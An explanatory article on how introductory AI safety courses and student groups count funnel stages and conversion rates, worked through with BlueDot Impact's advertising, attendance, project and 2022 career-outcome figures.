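# Funnel and conversion metrics for introductory AI safety courses and university groups

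## What introductory courses and student groups do, and how a funnel is counted

An introductory AI safety course is a part-time or short intensive programme of readings and small-group discussion for people new to AI safety, the field devoted to preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Non-profit organisations run such courses online for applicants from many countries. Student groups run their own versions at universities and often call them intro fellowships. Organisers hope some participants will go on to research, policy or other full-time work in the field, and many try to count those who do.

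Organisers usually track participants with a funnel, an ordered series of stages from first contact to full-time work, with fewer people at each stage. A conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach a named later stage. To calculate one, organisers have to decide whom to include in the denominator, what counts as reaching a stage, and how long after the course to check on people's careers (the outcome window). Organisers make these choices differently, so two courses can publish very different percentages for much the same result.

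### The format and where it came from

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that began in Cambridge, England, in August 2022 and now works from London. It directs most newcomers to *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The course runs over five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants read and write for three hours, then join around eight peers and a facilitator who knows the field for a two-hour video call. People who complete the course get a certificate. BlueDot calls each small group a cohort, though the word more commonly means everyone who takes the same round of a course. BlueDot says that the discussions let people clear up confusions, argue and get to know one another, and that meeting regularly motivates them to do the reading.

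Student groups hold regular meetings, but the rest of the format varies. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer course from a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lasts eight weeks and involves no work outside the meetings. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, at Harvard, also lasts eight weeks and runs every semester and summer. In early 2025 Oxford's group, OAISI, asked for two hours a week over six weeks. Five to eight people read the texts during the session, and they had to be accepted again before the specialised second half. These differences affect how groups count who did the reading. A group that reads together can treat attendance as fair evidence of reading, whereas organisers who set reading for home need other evidence, such as the boxes that BlueDot's participants tick on its website.

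Many courses also end with a project, which may be a small experiment, a piece of writing or a policy analysis. In BlueDot's 2024 alignment courses, the project was the final phase of the course. BlueDot now runs a separate Project Sprint, which people apply for after finishing a second course, *Technical AI Safety*. The same kind of project can therefore count towards completing one course and as a next step after another.

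The AI Safety Fundamentals course, from which BlueDot grew, began as a way to fix a problem with a reading group. Around 2020 Jamie Bernardi, later a co-founder of BlueDot, was running a casual group in Cambridge that discussed technical AI safety papers. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts. A fellow organiser worked with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, on a curriculum to bring beginners up to the group's level. They tried it in early 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups, then opened applications online for a second round that summer. The organiser had expected about 50 applicants. Different sources put the actual number at 230, 258 or 268, so even the simplest count in a funnel can be uncertain.

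The team behind those early rounds set up BlueDot Impact to focus on courses. Its stated aim was to help people who were interested in important problems but wanted support before changing career. By the end of 2023, it estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula in their own courses. BlueDot's rules let these groups issue certificates in their own name but not in BlueDot's, so reading the curriculum with a university group makes someone a graduate of that group, not of BlueDot.

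### A picture borrowed from selling

Groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, ran weekly seminars earlier and also had a funnel. *University Groups Should Run Socials* recounts that the movement's university groups had settled on an intro fellowship of six to ten weeks as the standard way to introduce new members. The Cambridge organisers modelled their programme on this fellowship.

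In May 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was publishing simple models of community building (*CEA update, May 2018*, 2018). One of them borrowed the sales funnel, in which many people take an interest in a product, fewer read about a particular version, fewer still buy it, and some buy again. A business uses the funnel to decide where to put its effort. For example, if the payment page works well but nobody visits the site, the business should work on attracting visitors. CEA's version led from audience to followers, participants, contributors and finally a core, and CEA was concentrating on the last step at the time. It also noted that customers rarely meet, while members of a community influence how involved other members become.

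A companion guide from the Centre for Effective Altruism applied the funnel to student groups. People enter when they first hear the ideas, and they either leave at some stage, which the guide calls leakage, or reach the bottom as committed people in high-impact careers. The guide described leakage as an acceptable result of setting priorities, since an hour spent with one committed member can't be spent with several newcomers. It described getting a few people all the way through as more important than getting everyone to the next stage. An organiser who takes that view will not be alarmed by a steep drop between two stages and may have caused it deliberately.

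The end point of the funnel has changed. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Concentric Circles model* allowed several ways of belonging to the core, including work for a like-minded organisation and "earning to give", which means taking a paid job in order to donate. AI safety organisers generally put full-time work on AI safety at the end. Agarwalla and Khandelwal, who criticise the Centre's funnel, point out that it defines its segments by what a person contributes to the movement's goals. They compare it to headlights that light up one stretch of road and leave the rest dark. Such a count can easily miss a person's own reasons for staying, leaving or going elsewhere.

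### The stages and their records

The funnel for an introductory AI safety course has roughly eight stages. Organisers keep a different kind of record at each stage, and the wait for reliable information grows from hours at the first stage to years at the last.

| Stage | Whom organisers count | Usual record | When they can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | People who saw an advertisement, a stall or the course's web page | Web analytics, advertising accounts, mailing lists | Within hours, but only roughly |
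| Applied | People who sent in the form | Application forms | At the deadline |
| Accepted | People with an offer of a place | Admission decisions | Days or weeks later |
| Started | People who came to the first session | Session log | In the first week |
| Attended | People present at a given session | Session log or facilitator's form | Every week |
| Completed | People who met the course's condition for finishing | Attendance totals, projects, certificates | When the course ends |
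| Took a next step | People who did a further project, joined a research programme or helped to organise a group | Surveys, other programmes' lists | Months later |
| Began full-time work | People with a job or funded position in AI safety | Surveys, public profiles | Often years later |

The top of the funnel is the hardest part to count well. Analytics software counts visits and devices, and one person may account for several of each. BlueDot's course pages ask visitors to accept cookies that link visits to applications, so the link is missing for anyone who declines. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024), a BlueDot staff member, conceded that the organisation had not collected good data on its paid advertisements and that the advertisements had brought in too few people to analyse.

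Some accepted applicants drop out without saying so before the first session, and organisers can include or exclude them when calculating the attendance rate. For its March 2024 alignment course, BlueDot asked accepted applicants to confirm their place by submitting the hours when they could meet. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 93% of those who confirmed reached their first session. This figure excludes anyone who received an offer and never replied, so the rate for everyone accepted could only be the same or lower.

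Attendance rates depend on how attendance is recorded and who counts as enrolled. In 2022, BlueDot Impact relied on a form that facilitators were supposed to fill in after each session, but it later admitted that they ignored it most of the time. In 2023, it built a meeting link that logs each participant on arrival. The March 2024 course automatically removed people who missed two sessions in a row, and a bug caused some people to be removed wrongly. Such removals can raise the attendance rate without any change in attendance. If the same six people in a discussion group of eight attend every week and the other two never do, the attendance rate is 75%. Once the two absentees are removed, the rate among those still enrolled is 100%.

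The definition of "completed" varies most from course to course. For March 2024, BlueDot gave certificates to people who attended almost all of the sessions in the learning phase, and to people who attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. The team settled on this rule late. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, a page for courses built on an online textbook, lists common conditions for completion: attendance at 80% or more of the sessions, reading and active discussion, and a final project or an equivalent contribution. Someone who attended every session but submitted no project would complete the course under BlueDot's rule but could fail under the Atlas conditions. In summer 2021, the Cambridge organisers reported another measure, the number of people who attended at least 75% of the discussions.

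Organisers have to seek out information about participants' careers. BlueDot followed up its 2022 participants by using their application forms as a baseline, searching for them on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sending a survey in January 2024, about two years after they had described their plans. A public profile usually gives an employer and a start date, but seldom a reason for the move. A person who has no online presence and ignores the survey will look the same as a person who left the field.

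### Two kinds of rate, and six people

Number the stages in order and write n(i) for the number of people at stage i. The stage-to-stage conversion rate is

r(i) = n(i) / n(i − 1)

and the cumulative conversion rate from an earlier stage a to a later stage b is

C(a, b) = n(b) / n(a) = r(a + 1) × r(a + 2) × … × r(b).

The first formula locates the drop. The second gives the share who get from any chosen starting point to any chosen end.

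A hypothetical course's advertisements reach 1,000 people. Of these, 200 apply and the organisers accept 100. Eighty start, 60 finish, and six work in AI safety some years later.

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before | The six as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 1,000 | – | 0.6% |
| Applied | 200 | 20% | 3% |
| Accepted | 100 | 50% | 6% |
| Started | 80 | 80% | 7.5% |
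| Finished | 60 | 75% | 10% |
| Working in AI safety | 6 | 10% | – |

Multiplying the stage-to-stage rates gives 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.006, the 0.6% in the top row. The organisers could truthfully say that 10% of their graduates work in the field, or that 3% of their applicants do, and both figures would describe the same six people. A funder who pays for every place on offer has reason to prefer the 6% figure. Someone deciding whether to buy more advertising needs the 0.6% figure and the cost of reaching a thousand people.

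A higher rate can also accompany a worse result. If the organisers had accepted only the 50 strongest applicants, and these had included five of the six who ended up in the field, the share of accepted people who ended up there would have risen from 6% to 10%, but the number of alumni working there would have fallen by one. Stricter admission can raise every later rate in the table even if the teaching does not improve.

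Survey percentages are shares of the people who answered, a number organisers do not always mention. In the summer 2021 round, the Cambridge organisers accepted 168 people. About 120 of them (71%) came to at least three-quarters of the discussions, and 83 (49%) filled in the feedback form, so every percentage from that form is a share of 83. In the invented course, if 30 of the 60 graduates replied to a careers survey and five of the 30 worked in AI safety, the survey would give 17%, when the true figure was 10%. People with good news may be more likely to reply, so a survey could easily overstate the share in this way.

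Learning sites can lose people at different stages, so comparing them overall requires the cumulative rate as well as the rate at each step. *MOOCs and the Funnel of Participation* (Clow, 2013) adapts the marketing funnel to massive open online courses (MOOCs) and similar learning sites, with four stages: awareness, registration, activity and progress. iSpot, a site where beginners learn to identify wildlife, had 390,000 unique visitors. About 5% of them registered, and 43% of those who registered contributed something, which makes 2.3% of visitors. openED, an open business course, registered a higher share of its 15,500 visitors (9%), but only 14% of those who registered contributed, which makes 1.3% of visitors.

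Open courses lose most of their registered students. Clow cites the first course from MITx, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's online programme, which about 5% of participants passed (7,157 of more than 150,000). The invented course's completion rate, 75% of starters, is fifteen times as high, but the two counts start at different points. Anyone could join the open course with a few clicks, so the less committed left after they had registered. An AI safety course with an application form and an admission decision turns many such people away, or puts them off, before the count of starters begins. Small discussion groups may well help keep people too, but comparing completion rates cannot separate their effect from that of the application form.

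### People who skip, repeat and return

The formulas work well only if everyone at a later stage has passed through all the earlier ones, and many people have not. BlueDot recommends *AGI Strategy* before *Technical AI Safety* but does not require it, and it invites applicants who come through a university group or their own reading. Someone who takes a student group's course in the autumn and BlueDot's in the spring may be counted as a new participant in both funnels. Some people apply twice before they get in, some drop out in week three to start a job, and a few already work in the field when they apply. The guide from the Centre for Effective Altruism called its stages "somewhat arbitrary" and added that not every person needs every sub-stage.

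To handle this, organisers have to match names rather than divide totals. The conversion rate from stage A to stage B is then the number of people on both lists divided by the number on list A. Suppose two of the six people from the invented course dropped out before the end and entered the field later. Dividing totals still gives 6 out of 60, or 10% of graduates, but matching gives 4 out of 60, or 6.7%. The rate for starters remains 7.5%, because all six started. Without matching, a conversion rate can exceed 100%, for example when a project programme takes in more people from outside than the course before it had graduates.

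Matching doesn't settle whether a departure is a failure. One participant in the summer 2021 round reported feeling more certain afterwards that a career strictly in AI safety was the wrong path, and planned to keep reading out of interest. A funnel counts that person as a loss, but after five years of toying with the idea, they may have spent the summer well. Clow raises the same difficulty about open courses, where a learner who takes what they need and leaves may be a success, and warns that drop-out rates depend heavily on exactly how they are defined.

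### Early measures as stand-ins

In a review of its June 2024 alignment course, BlueDot Impact explained why it measures more than whether graduates move into full-time work. It wants more people with the motivation, skills and context to have a positive effect on the world's most important problems. Measuring this directly would require knowing what graduates had achieved and how much the course had contributed. Any change would also take a long time to show, because many graduates need further training first. BlueDot launches new rounds every few months, so it cannot wait until the previous participants' careers are clear before revising the syllabus.

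So it uses proxies, several of them with conditions. It counts more accepted participants as an improvement if the admission standard stays the same, and higher ratings for the readings if people still learn what the course sets out to teach. It also counts higher attendance, better self-reported understanding of the material, and more and better projects. The conditions matter because an organiser could otherwise fill places by lowering the admission standard, or raise ratings by assigning easier texts.

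The student-group guide draws the same distinction using the management terms "lag" and "lead" metrics. Lag metrics measure the goal, such as how many members are in high-impact careers or intend to take them, while lead metrics measure the activities that should bring it about. The guide warns that a measure can stop tracking success once people start to optimise for it, for example by handing out books to people who do not want them. Some measures fall between the two types. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%* describes work with university group leaders to count the people whom their programmes had helped to become "highly engaged" over two school years. This count is closer to the goal than attendance and much quicker to observe than a career, but it depends on how engagement is defined.

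An early measure, such as a course's completion rate, may be a poor guide to how many people a group retains later. *University Groups Should Run Socials* reports that effective altruism intro fellowships at similar universities lose similar shares of their members, but that the groups differ widely in how many people they keep afterwards. The comparison is informal, and AI safety groups may not follow the same pattern. If they do, two groups could report equal completion rates while one retains most of its graduates and the other hardly any.

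## BlueDot's June 2024 course: from advertisement to finished project

BlueDot ran its AI Alignment course, an introduction to technical AI safety research, from June to October 2024. The course has since changed, but BlueDot published figures for most stages of this round, from the price of an advertisement to the quality of finished projects. Most of these figures come from *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024), which compares the round with the one that began in March 2024. BlueDot Impact had reviewed the March round in three articles, which it wrote mainly for its own staff but also for local groups, job applicants and possible funders.

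In both rounds, participants began with a learning phase, in which they read the material and met weekly to discuss it. They then spent about 20 hours on a project of their own and kept meeting to report progress.

### How BlueDot came to have attendance figures

At the start of 2023, BlueDot lacked the data for such a review. It hosted its courses on a static web page, did not know whether participants were doing the reading, and knew about attendance only from patchy self-reports. In 2022 it had relied on forms that facilitators mostly ignored. During 2023 it introduced tick-boxes for the readings and log-ins for the sessions. It also automated moves between discussion groups, which had taken staff five to ten minutes each.

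The log-ins are much better evidence than the ticks. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that optional readings rarely had ticks from more than 20 participants, but suspected that some people read them without ticking the box. The website also lost some ticks.

BlueDot taught the alignment course in early 2023, before it had session logs, so Jones's figure for that round, 44% attendance at the last session of the learning phase, is only a best estimate. BlueDot did not teach the course again until March 2024, so the March and June 2024 rounds are the first two that anyone can compare using session logs.

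### What an applicant cost

BlueDot advertised the June round on LinkedIn, Twitter (now X), Reddit, Blind (an anonymous forum for employees) and DEV Community (a site for software developers). It mostly targeted working professionals with experience in software or machine learning. University students were much cheaper to reach, but BlueDot left them out because undergraduates in earlier rounds had attended less, submitted weaker projects and been less likely to go on to work in the field.

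Jones gives up to four costs for each platform. Dividing one cost by the next gives the conversion rate between the two stages, because the total spent cancels out:

share of clicks that became applications = cost per click / cost per application

For LinkedIn this is £1.67 / £75.83, or 2.2%. The last two columns below come from this calculation.

| Platform | Cost per 1,000 views | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted applicant | Clicks that became applications | Applications accepted |
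|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £7.54 | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 | 2.2% | 33% |
| Twitter | £0.33 | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 | 0.15% | 40% |
| Reddit | £0.48 | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | – | 0.01% | None |
| Blind | £5.63 | £0.58 | £804.89 | – | 0.07% | None |
| DEV Community | £7.77 | £9.73 | – | – | None | – |

Clicks on Twitter cost about an eighth as much as clicks on LinkedIn, but BlueDot needed about 680 of them per application, compared with 45 on LinkedIn. Reddit had the cheapest clicks, but BlueDot needed more than 9,000 of them per application. An organiser who chose platforms by cost per click would have spent the whole budget on Reddit and accepted nobody. BlueDot partly blamed the wording of its advertisement, which matters more on Reddit than the picture does, but acknowledged that Reddit might convert badly whatever the advertisement said.

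The same arithmetic can forecast how many applications an ad campaign will bring. BlueDot Impact's *3 lessons we learned from launching ads on dev* works through the numbers for a $1,000 campaign. With 100,000 views and a click rate of 0.2%, the ads would get 200 clicks. If 4% of those people reach the application form and 15% of those eight apply, the campaign yields 1.2 applications. The DEV ads actually brought none. BlueDot concluded that it should have asked DEV about the expected click rate before paying.

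These rates are less exact than they look. BlueDot gave each advertisement a share of the credit for an applicant, based on tags in the links and applicants' answers about where they had heard of the course. Someone who clicked a LinkedIn advertisement but had already heard of the course from a friend might count as 0.7 of an applicant for LinkedIn. An advertisement gets too little credit when people click it but apply later through another link, and too much when they copy its tagged link and send it to friends. The platforms' own counts were worse. Twitter's tracking of applications did not work, and LinkedIn's left out users in the European Economic Area. The answer "LinkedIn" was also ambiguous, so BlueDot ran a survey asking whether people meant an advertisement, somebody's post or a private message.

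BlueDot reported that LinkedIn applicants had a higher acceptance rate than those from other sources, but its costs imply rates of 33% for LinkedIn and 40% for Twitter. BlueDot may have pooled Twitter with Reddit and Blind, from which it accepted nobody. There may also have been so few applicants that one or two decisions could reverse the order.

Some accepted applicants drop out or never submit a project. BlueDot also advertised its March round on LinkedIn. Jones found that 33% of the participants recruited that way dropped out, against an average of 17%, and none submitted a high-quality project. These figures may not apply to June, because the group was small and BlueDot changed its advertisements in between. If June's LinkedIn recruits submitted projects at that round's average rate of 50%, each project cost about £455 in advertising. If they dropped out as often as the March recruits,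 each project cost more. BlueDot published the advertising results while the June course was still running, so it could not yet check how many of these recruits submitted projects.

BlueDot may have reached most participants without paying for advertising. In March, about 60% of the people it accepted had come through a recommendation, and another 8% had found the course through a search engine. People who found it through search had the lowest drop-out rate, at 7%.

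### Two accounts of the same attendance

According to Jones, 67% of participants attended session 8 in June, down from 71% in March. But in March, session 8 opened the project phase, after seven learning sessions. In June it was the last of eight learning sessions, because BlueDot had added one on making models harder to trick, removing dangerous knowledge from them and containing those that might misbehave.

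The 71% also differs from the figures Jones reported in July, which were 74% at session 7, 54% at session 8 and 39% at the last project session. The 71% may be a later recount of session 7. The size and even the direction of the difference depend on which figure is used.

| Sessions compared | March 2024 | June 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Session 8", as the June review gives it | 71% | 67% | −4 points |
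| Last learning session, using the March review | 74% | 67% | −7 points |
| Session 8, using the March review | 54% | 67% | +13 points |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because many people left in March when projects began. It shows attendance falling by seven points, and Jones thinks the extra week was probably the cause. His March figures only weakly support this. Attendance fell from 75% to 74% between sessions 6 and 7, and he argued at the time that having one session fewer made little difference to comparisons with older courses. If the extra week in June lowered attendance by about as much, it would explain one of the seven points. A week added in the middle of a course might lower attendance more than one near the end, when the least committed people have already left.

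The mix of participants can matter more than one extra week. In March, professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5. Jones suggests that professionals keep more regular hours and that those who sign up for an online course may be unusually serious about it. Excluding people who never attended raises the averages to 8.5 sessions for professionals and 7.6 for undergraduates, and narrows the gap between them from 1.7 sessions to 0.9. The ratio of each group's two averages implies that about 11% of professionals and 22% of undergraduates attended no sessions. Those shares are hard to reconcile with the 93% of confirmed participants who reached their first meeting, unless the averages also include people who never confirmed their place.

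### More projects, and better marks

The project figures improved much more clearly.

| Round | Participants who submitted a project | Submissions judged high-quality | Participants who submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 17% | – | – |
| March 2024 | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 56% | 28% |

The last column is the product of the two before it (0.36 × 0.42 = 0.15 and 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28). If the share judged high-quality had stayed at 42%, the increase in submissions would have raised the last column to 21%, so about half of the improvement depends on the judging.

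BlueDot counted a project as high quality only if it was new, clearly communicated, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others. In March, staff, facilitators and contacts judged the projects. For June, BlueDot advertised for judges, tested them on a sample project and hired those who passed. The new judges may have been a little more generous or a little stricter, which BlueDot could have checked by having them mark some of the March projects. Jones's own impression was of a smaller improvement than the near doubling in the table. He thought participants' writing was only slightly better than in March, and that most people's ability to tell good research ideas from bad had gone from poor to okay.

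The March baseline of 36% was also provisional when Jones first reported it. He expected late submissions to add one to three points. The 2023 figure is a poor baseline too, because BlueDot was trying projects for the first time and later described them as more like career planning than research. The rise from 17% to 36% therefore compares two different tasks.

For the June course, BlueDot kept people in the same discussion group throughout. In March it had regrouped them by topic when projects began, hoping that people doing similar work could help one another. In June it also gave participants templates for the proposal and write-up, showed them good earlier projects, and asked them more explicitly to set goals, report on them and comment on one another's work. Jones thinks these changes may explain why more people kept coming during the project phase, but he is unsure which ones mattered.

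Keeping groups together has the best independent support. One facilitator in March reported that the new project groups were much less engaged and lost far more people than the original groups, whose members had bonded. Some participants also said they would have preferred to stay in their original groups. BlueDot then kept groups together in a governance course that began in April 2024, and an early analysis suggested that more people continued into projects. The templates had no such separate trial, though Jones thinks the proposal template helped people choose better ideas.

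A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects, because everyone in June got all the changes at once. BlueDot had also revised its application questions and advertising, so the course may have attracted different kinds of people. This could matter a good deal, because in March 27% of doctoral students submitted a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdoctoral researchers and professors. To isolate the effect of the templates, BlueDot could have given them to a random half of the discussion groups and compared submissions within the same round. It would have had to randomise groups rather than individuals, since members of a group would share templates with each other.

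### When discussion groups shrink

Attendance falls unevenly, so some groups become too small for a useful discussion. BlueDot Impact placed five to eight people in each group, and one March participant complained of having only two or three regulars. The Centre for Effective Altruism has had the same problem in its own discussion programme. In *Attendance*, it asks facilitators to get in touch once three or fewer people are taking part, because participants report that low attendance makes discussions worse.

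In response, BlueDot disbanded the smallest groups and moved their members to other groups. This gave the remaining participants more people to talk to, but some lost the group they knew and others had to meet at a new time. Participants and facilitators told BlueDot this was frustrating. In one case, BlueDot gave a group little warning and no chance to continue, which Jones says was likely a mistake.

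Merging groups can also make attendance look better than it is if organisers track only the size of meetings. Suppose two groups of eight each have three people who still come. The organisers merge them, and one of the six cannot make the new time. Average meeting size rises from three to five, but total attendance falls from six to five, or from 38% to 31% of the 16 who started. The loss could still be worth it, because the merged group might keep its five members longer than two groups of three would have lasted.

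Participants also chose to switch groups. Jones reports that BlueDot received 1,052 switch requests during the March round, about 15% of which staff had to handle by hand. BlueDot recorded an absence whenever someone missed the session on their own schedule, even if they joined another group that week. Attendance and absences therefore don't necessarily add up to the number of sessions, since a person who switched every week could attend the whole course and still be marked absent each week.

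Attendance is an even weaker guide during the project phase. Some people in March met their facilitator one to one because that suited them better, and others skipped meetings to spend more time on the work. Both groups were missing from the session log even though they were working on their projects.

BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, as of November 2025, require participants to prepare, arrive on time and attend a discussion every week. Anyone who cannot make their usual session should join another group, and anyone who misses the week entirely should ask their facilitator how to catch up. BlueDot may send a formal written warning to people who break these rules and, in very rare cases, remove them, though it makes allowance for illness and emergencies. This policy is more lenient than the automatic removals of March 2024.

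### The comparison with open online courses

In a single post, BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi gives average completion rates of about 75% for BlueDot's courses and close to 80% for AI Safety Fundamentals, the programme this course belonged to. He puts the rate for open online courses at about 20%, while Jones cites 2% to 15% for those lasting eight weeks. By either account, BlueDot's completion rate was several times as high as that of open courses.

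Bernardi does not define completion, and BlueDot's figures vary widely with the definition. In March 2024, 74% of participants attended the last learning session, but only 39% attended the last project session and 36% submitted a project. Attendance at the last learning session was lower in earlier rounds, at an estimated 44% in the 2023 alignment course and 62% in a pandemics course later that year. An average of 75% must therefore come from other rounds or use a looser definition.

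BlueDot has used several conditions for its certificates. Participants in its 2024 governance course received one after submitting a project, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course*. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track* describes a shorter course that required people to attend all five discussions and do the independent study. A completion rate for the 2024 course would mostly reflect how many people could manage a project, while the rate for the shorter course would fall whenever somebody missed one discussion.

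The rates for the two kinds of course also start from different points, and BlueDot's is much lower if it starts from applications. BlueDot accepted about a third of June's LinkedIn applicants. If those accepted attended at the same rate as other participants, 67% of them reached session 8, or 22% of all LinkedIn applicants. That is almost the same as Bernardi's figure for open courses. Rejected applicants are not drop-outs, but the calculation shows how much selection can affect the rate.

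Completion rates can differ greatly depending on the starting point from which they are measured. *The Ruzuku Course Success Index* (Crystal, 2026) analysed about 1.25 million enrolments in more than 26,000 courses on Ruzuku, a company that hosts online courses. Students who were active in the first week completed their course 78.3% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the rest. This gap is nearly the same as Bernardi's, and it appears within one company's courses. First-week activity is partly a sign of motivation, so making reluctant students log in early would not necessarily make them finish.

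Courses with a similar format are a closer comparison. AI Safety Collab, which helps local groups run an eight-week course, reports that 63% of participants completed earlier rounds. Ruzuku puts completion at 53.4% for courses in which a group of students follows a schedule together, but warns that it cannot prove from its records why people finish. Jones also mentions university tutorials, which usually draw 30% to 60% of students. BlueDot's 74% in March is higher than all of these, so BlueDot was probably better than average at keeping people. But its lead is much smaller than the gap between 75% and 20%, and some of it may also come from selection.

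### Why BlueDot counted these things, and what it has published since

Jones wrote the June review to find improvements for the next round and did not try to estimate the course's impact. BlueDot used attendance, ratings and projects as quick proxies for impact. It counted a rise in them as progress only if everything else stayed equal, but other things changed between March and June. BlueDot was also working on an internal project, "operation priority paths", to get closer to measuring impact itself.

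Jones acknowledged that such measures miss a lot. For March, he identified strong participants by their applications, projects and facilitators' recommendations, and counted those who missed at most one session as highly engaged. He called both groupings "highly lossy proxies for impact". One participant who worked in national security did a promising project but could not share it. Others already had senior jobs in governments or think tanks and skipped the project to focus on that work. A course that attracted more such people might have more influence but a lower project rate.

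BlueDot's ranking of applicants supports the same conclusion. Facilitators recommended 11% of the applicants BlueDot ranked highest and 5% of the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). But the top-ranked applicants were only slightly more likely to submit a high-quality project (14% vs. 12%) and slightly less likely to be highly engaged (28% vs. 30%). Based on interviews, Jones suspected that the best applicants were more motivated but also busier, and that the two effects cancelled out. If so, attendance and project rates are more useful for finding problems with a course than for deciding whom to admit.

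BlueDot's more recent publications contain much less of this detail. The posts from early 2026 in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) are mostly participants' projects, interviews and career advice. Between April and November, BlueDot added posts on facilitation, expenses and a four-day teaching experiment, but no review of a full course round. Its page for *AGI Strategy* lists 12,000 people trained by BlueDot but no completion rate. BlueDot does ask independent groups that use its curricula to report how many people finished.

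Any new figures would also be hard to compare with those from 2024. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of applicants to *AGI Strategy* and about 75% of applicants to its governance course. It was also reading applications for signs of how people would behave in a live discussion, which selects directly for the kind of participant who attends. The 50% project rate has no later equivalent either, because a completion rate for the separate Project Sprint would count only people who had already chosen to do a project.

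## BlueDot's 2022 cohort: from 5% to 37% working on AI safety

The 2024 session logs and project marks don't cover what participants did after the course. To study careers, BlueDot used an early 2022 round of the alignment course, which its founders had run from Cambridge a few months before they set up the organisation. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for that round and made 342 offers (76%). It judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. Two years later, it found that 123 were working on AI safety about full time, a share it published as 37%.

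BlueDot published the results in June 2024, including on the discussion site LessWrong as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). It first described the people it counted as "having an impact", but changed the wording to "working on AI safety" after a reader objected that the two are different. BlueDot recorded where people worked and did not try to measure what they achieved there.

### How BlueDot found the 18 and the 123

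BlueDot used the application forms to judge who was already working on AI safety. The forms asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any AI safety experience, and career plans. For the later count, BlueDot looked up every participant online and surveyed the alumni in January 2024, looking for signs of work motivated by AI safety.

Looking people up has a clear advantage over a survey because it can count people who never reply. BlueDot also kept everyone with an offer in the denominator, so the 37% is too low if some of the people it could not trace were working in the field. The two-year window could also understate how many people eventually enter the field. The median participant in the previous round was 24, so some of the 2022 cohort were probably still studying in January 2024 and may have started work later.

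BlueDot did not publish how many people answered the survey or how many of the 123 it knew about only from a profile. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their career figures.

Other errors could make the count too high. BlueDot gave no rules for borderline cases, such as a doctoral student with one thesis chapter on AI safety, or an engineer at an AI company who works on reliability and regards it as safety work. The people judging these cases also knew that everyone on the list had received an offer, and they had an interest in the course looking good. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled earlier research on medical trials and found that they may overstate a treatment's benefits when the people assessing the results know who received it. The evidence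 was low certainty overall, but moderate certainty where assessors who knew and assessors who didn't were compared within the same trial.

A job title is easier to verify than most symptoms, so this bias probably affects borderline cases more than clear ones. It would also have to be very large to change the overall result. If BlueDot had wrongly counted one in five of the 105 people who entered the field after applying, the remaining 84 and the original 18 would still make up 30% of the cohort.

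BlueDot also took the before count (18) from what applicants wrote about themselves, but the after count (123) from a web search and a survey. Someone who was already doing relevant work in 2022 but described it poorly on the form would look like a new entrant. There are probably few such people, because the form asked directly about AI safety experience and applicants had good reason to mention it.

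### Offers, starters and graduates

BlueDot calls the 123 people "graduates", but it has no reliable attendance records for 2022, so it cannot know how many of them graduated. The 342 are everyone who received an offer, whether or not they attended a session.

In the previous round, in summer 2021, 71% of accepted participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. At the same rate, about 243 of the 342 people in the 2022 cohort would have done so. If all 123 people working in AI safety were among those 243, the share working in the field would rise to 51%. But if people who attended less entered the field at the same rate as everyone else, about 36 of the 123 would have missed more than a quarter of the discussions, and it would be harder to credit the course for their careers.

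Using offers as the denominator is more cautious, since removing the drop-outs would leave a group that was more committed from the start. For the same reason, medical researchers usually count everyone in a trial as part of the group they were assigned to.

The published 37% is slightly too high, because 123 out of 342 is 36.0%. To reach 37%, BlueDot would have needed at least 125 people in the field, or a cohort of no more than 336. It may have left a few people out of the calculation without saying so. There is a larger discrepancy in the number of participants. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives 400 for the organisation's first AI safety course in 2022, which would make the share 31%. The extra people may have been on the AI governance track, which the organisers ran alongside the alignment one. If so, 342 is the right number for this study.

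### Changed plans and assisted careers

Subtracting the 18 from the 123 leaves 105 people who had entered the field since applying. BlueDot Impact did not attribute all of these moves to the course. It used the application forms to group the 105 people by what they had planned to do.

Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career and either intended to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot compared these plans with what the 20 had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be working in AI safety without the course. In its closing summary, however, BlueDot attributed all 20 cases to the course.

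The other 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. Citing their survey answers, BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them.

This division is the most useful part of the study because it lets readers calculate a separate rate for each kind of claim. Each figure in the cost column below is the total cost of about £150,000 (342 students at BlueDot's figure of roughly £440 each) divided by the number of people in that row.

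| Who is counted | People | Share of offers | Course cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone working in the field in 2024 | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
| People who entered after applying | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
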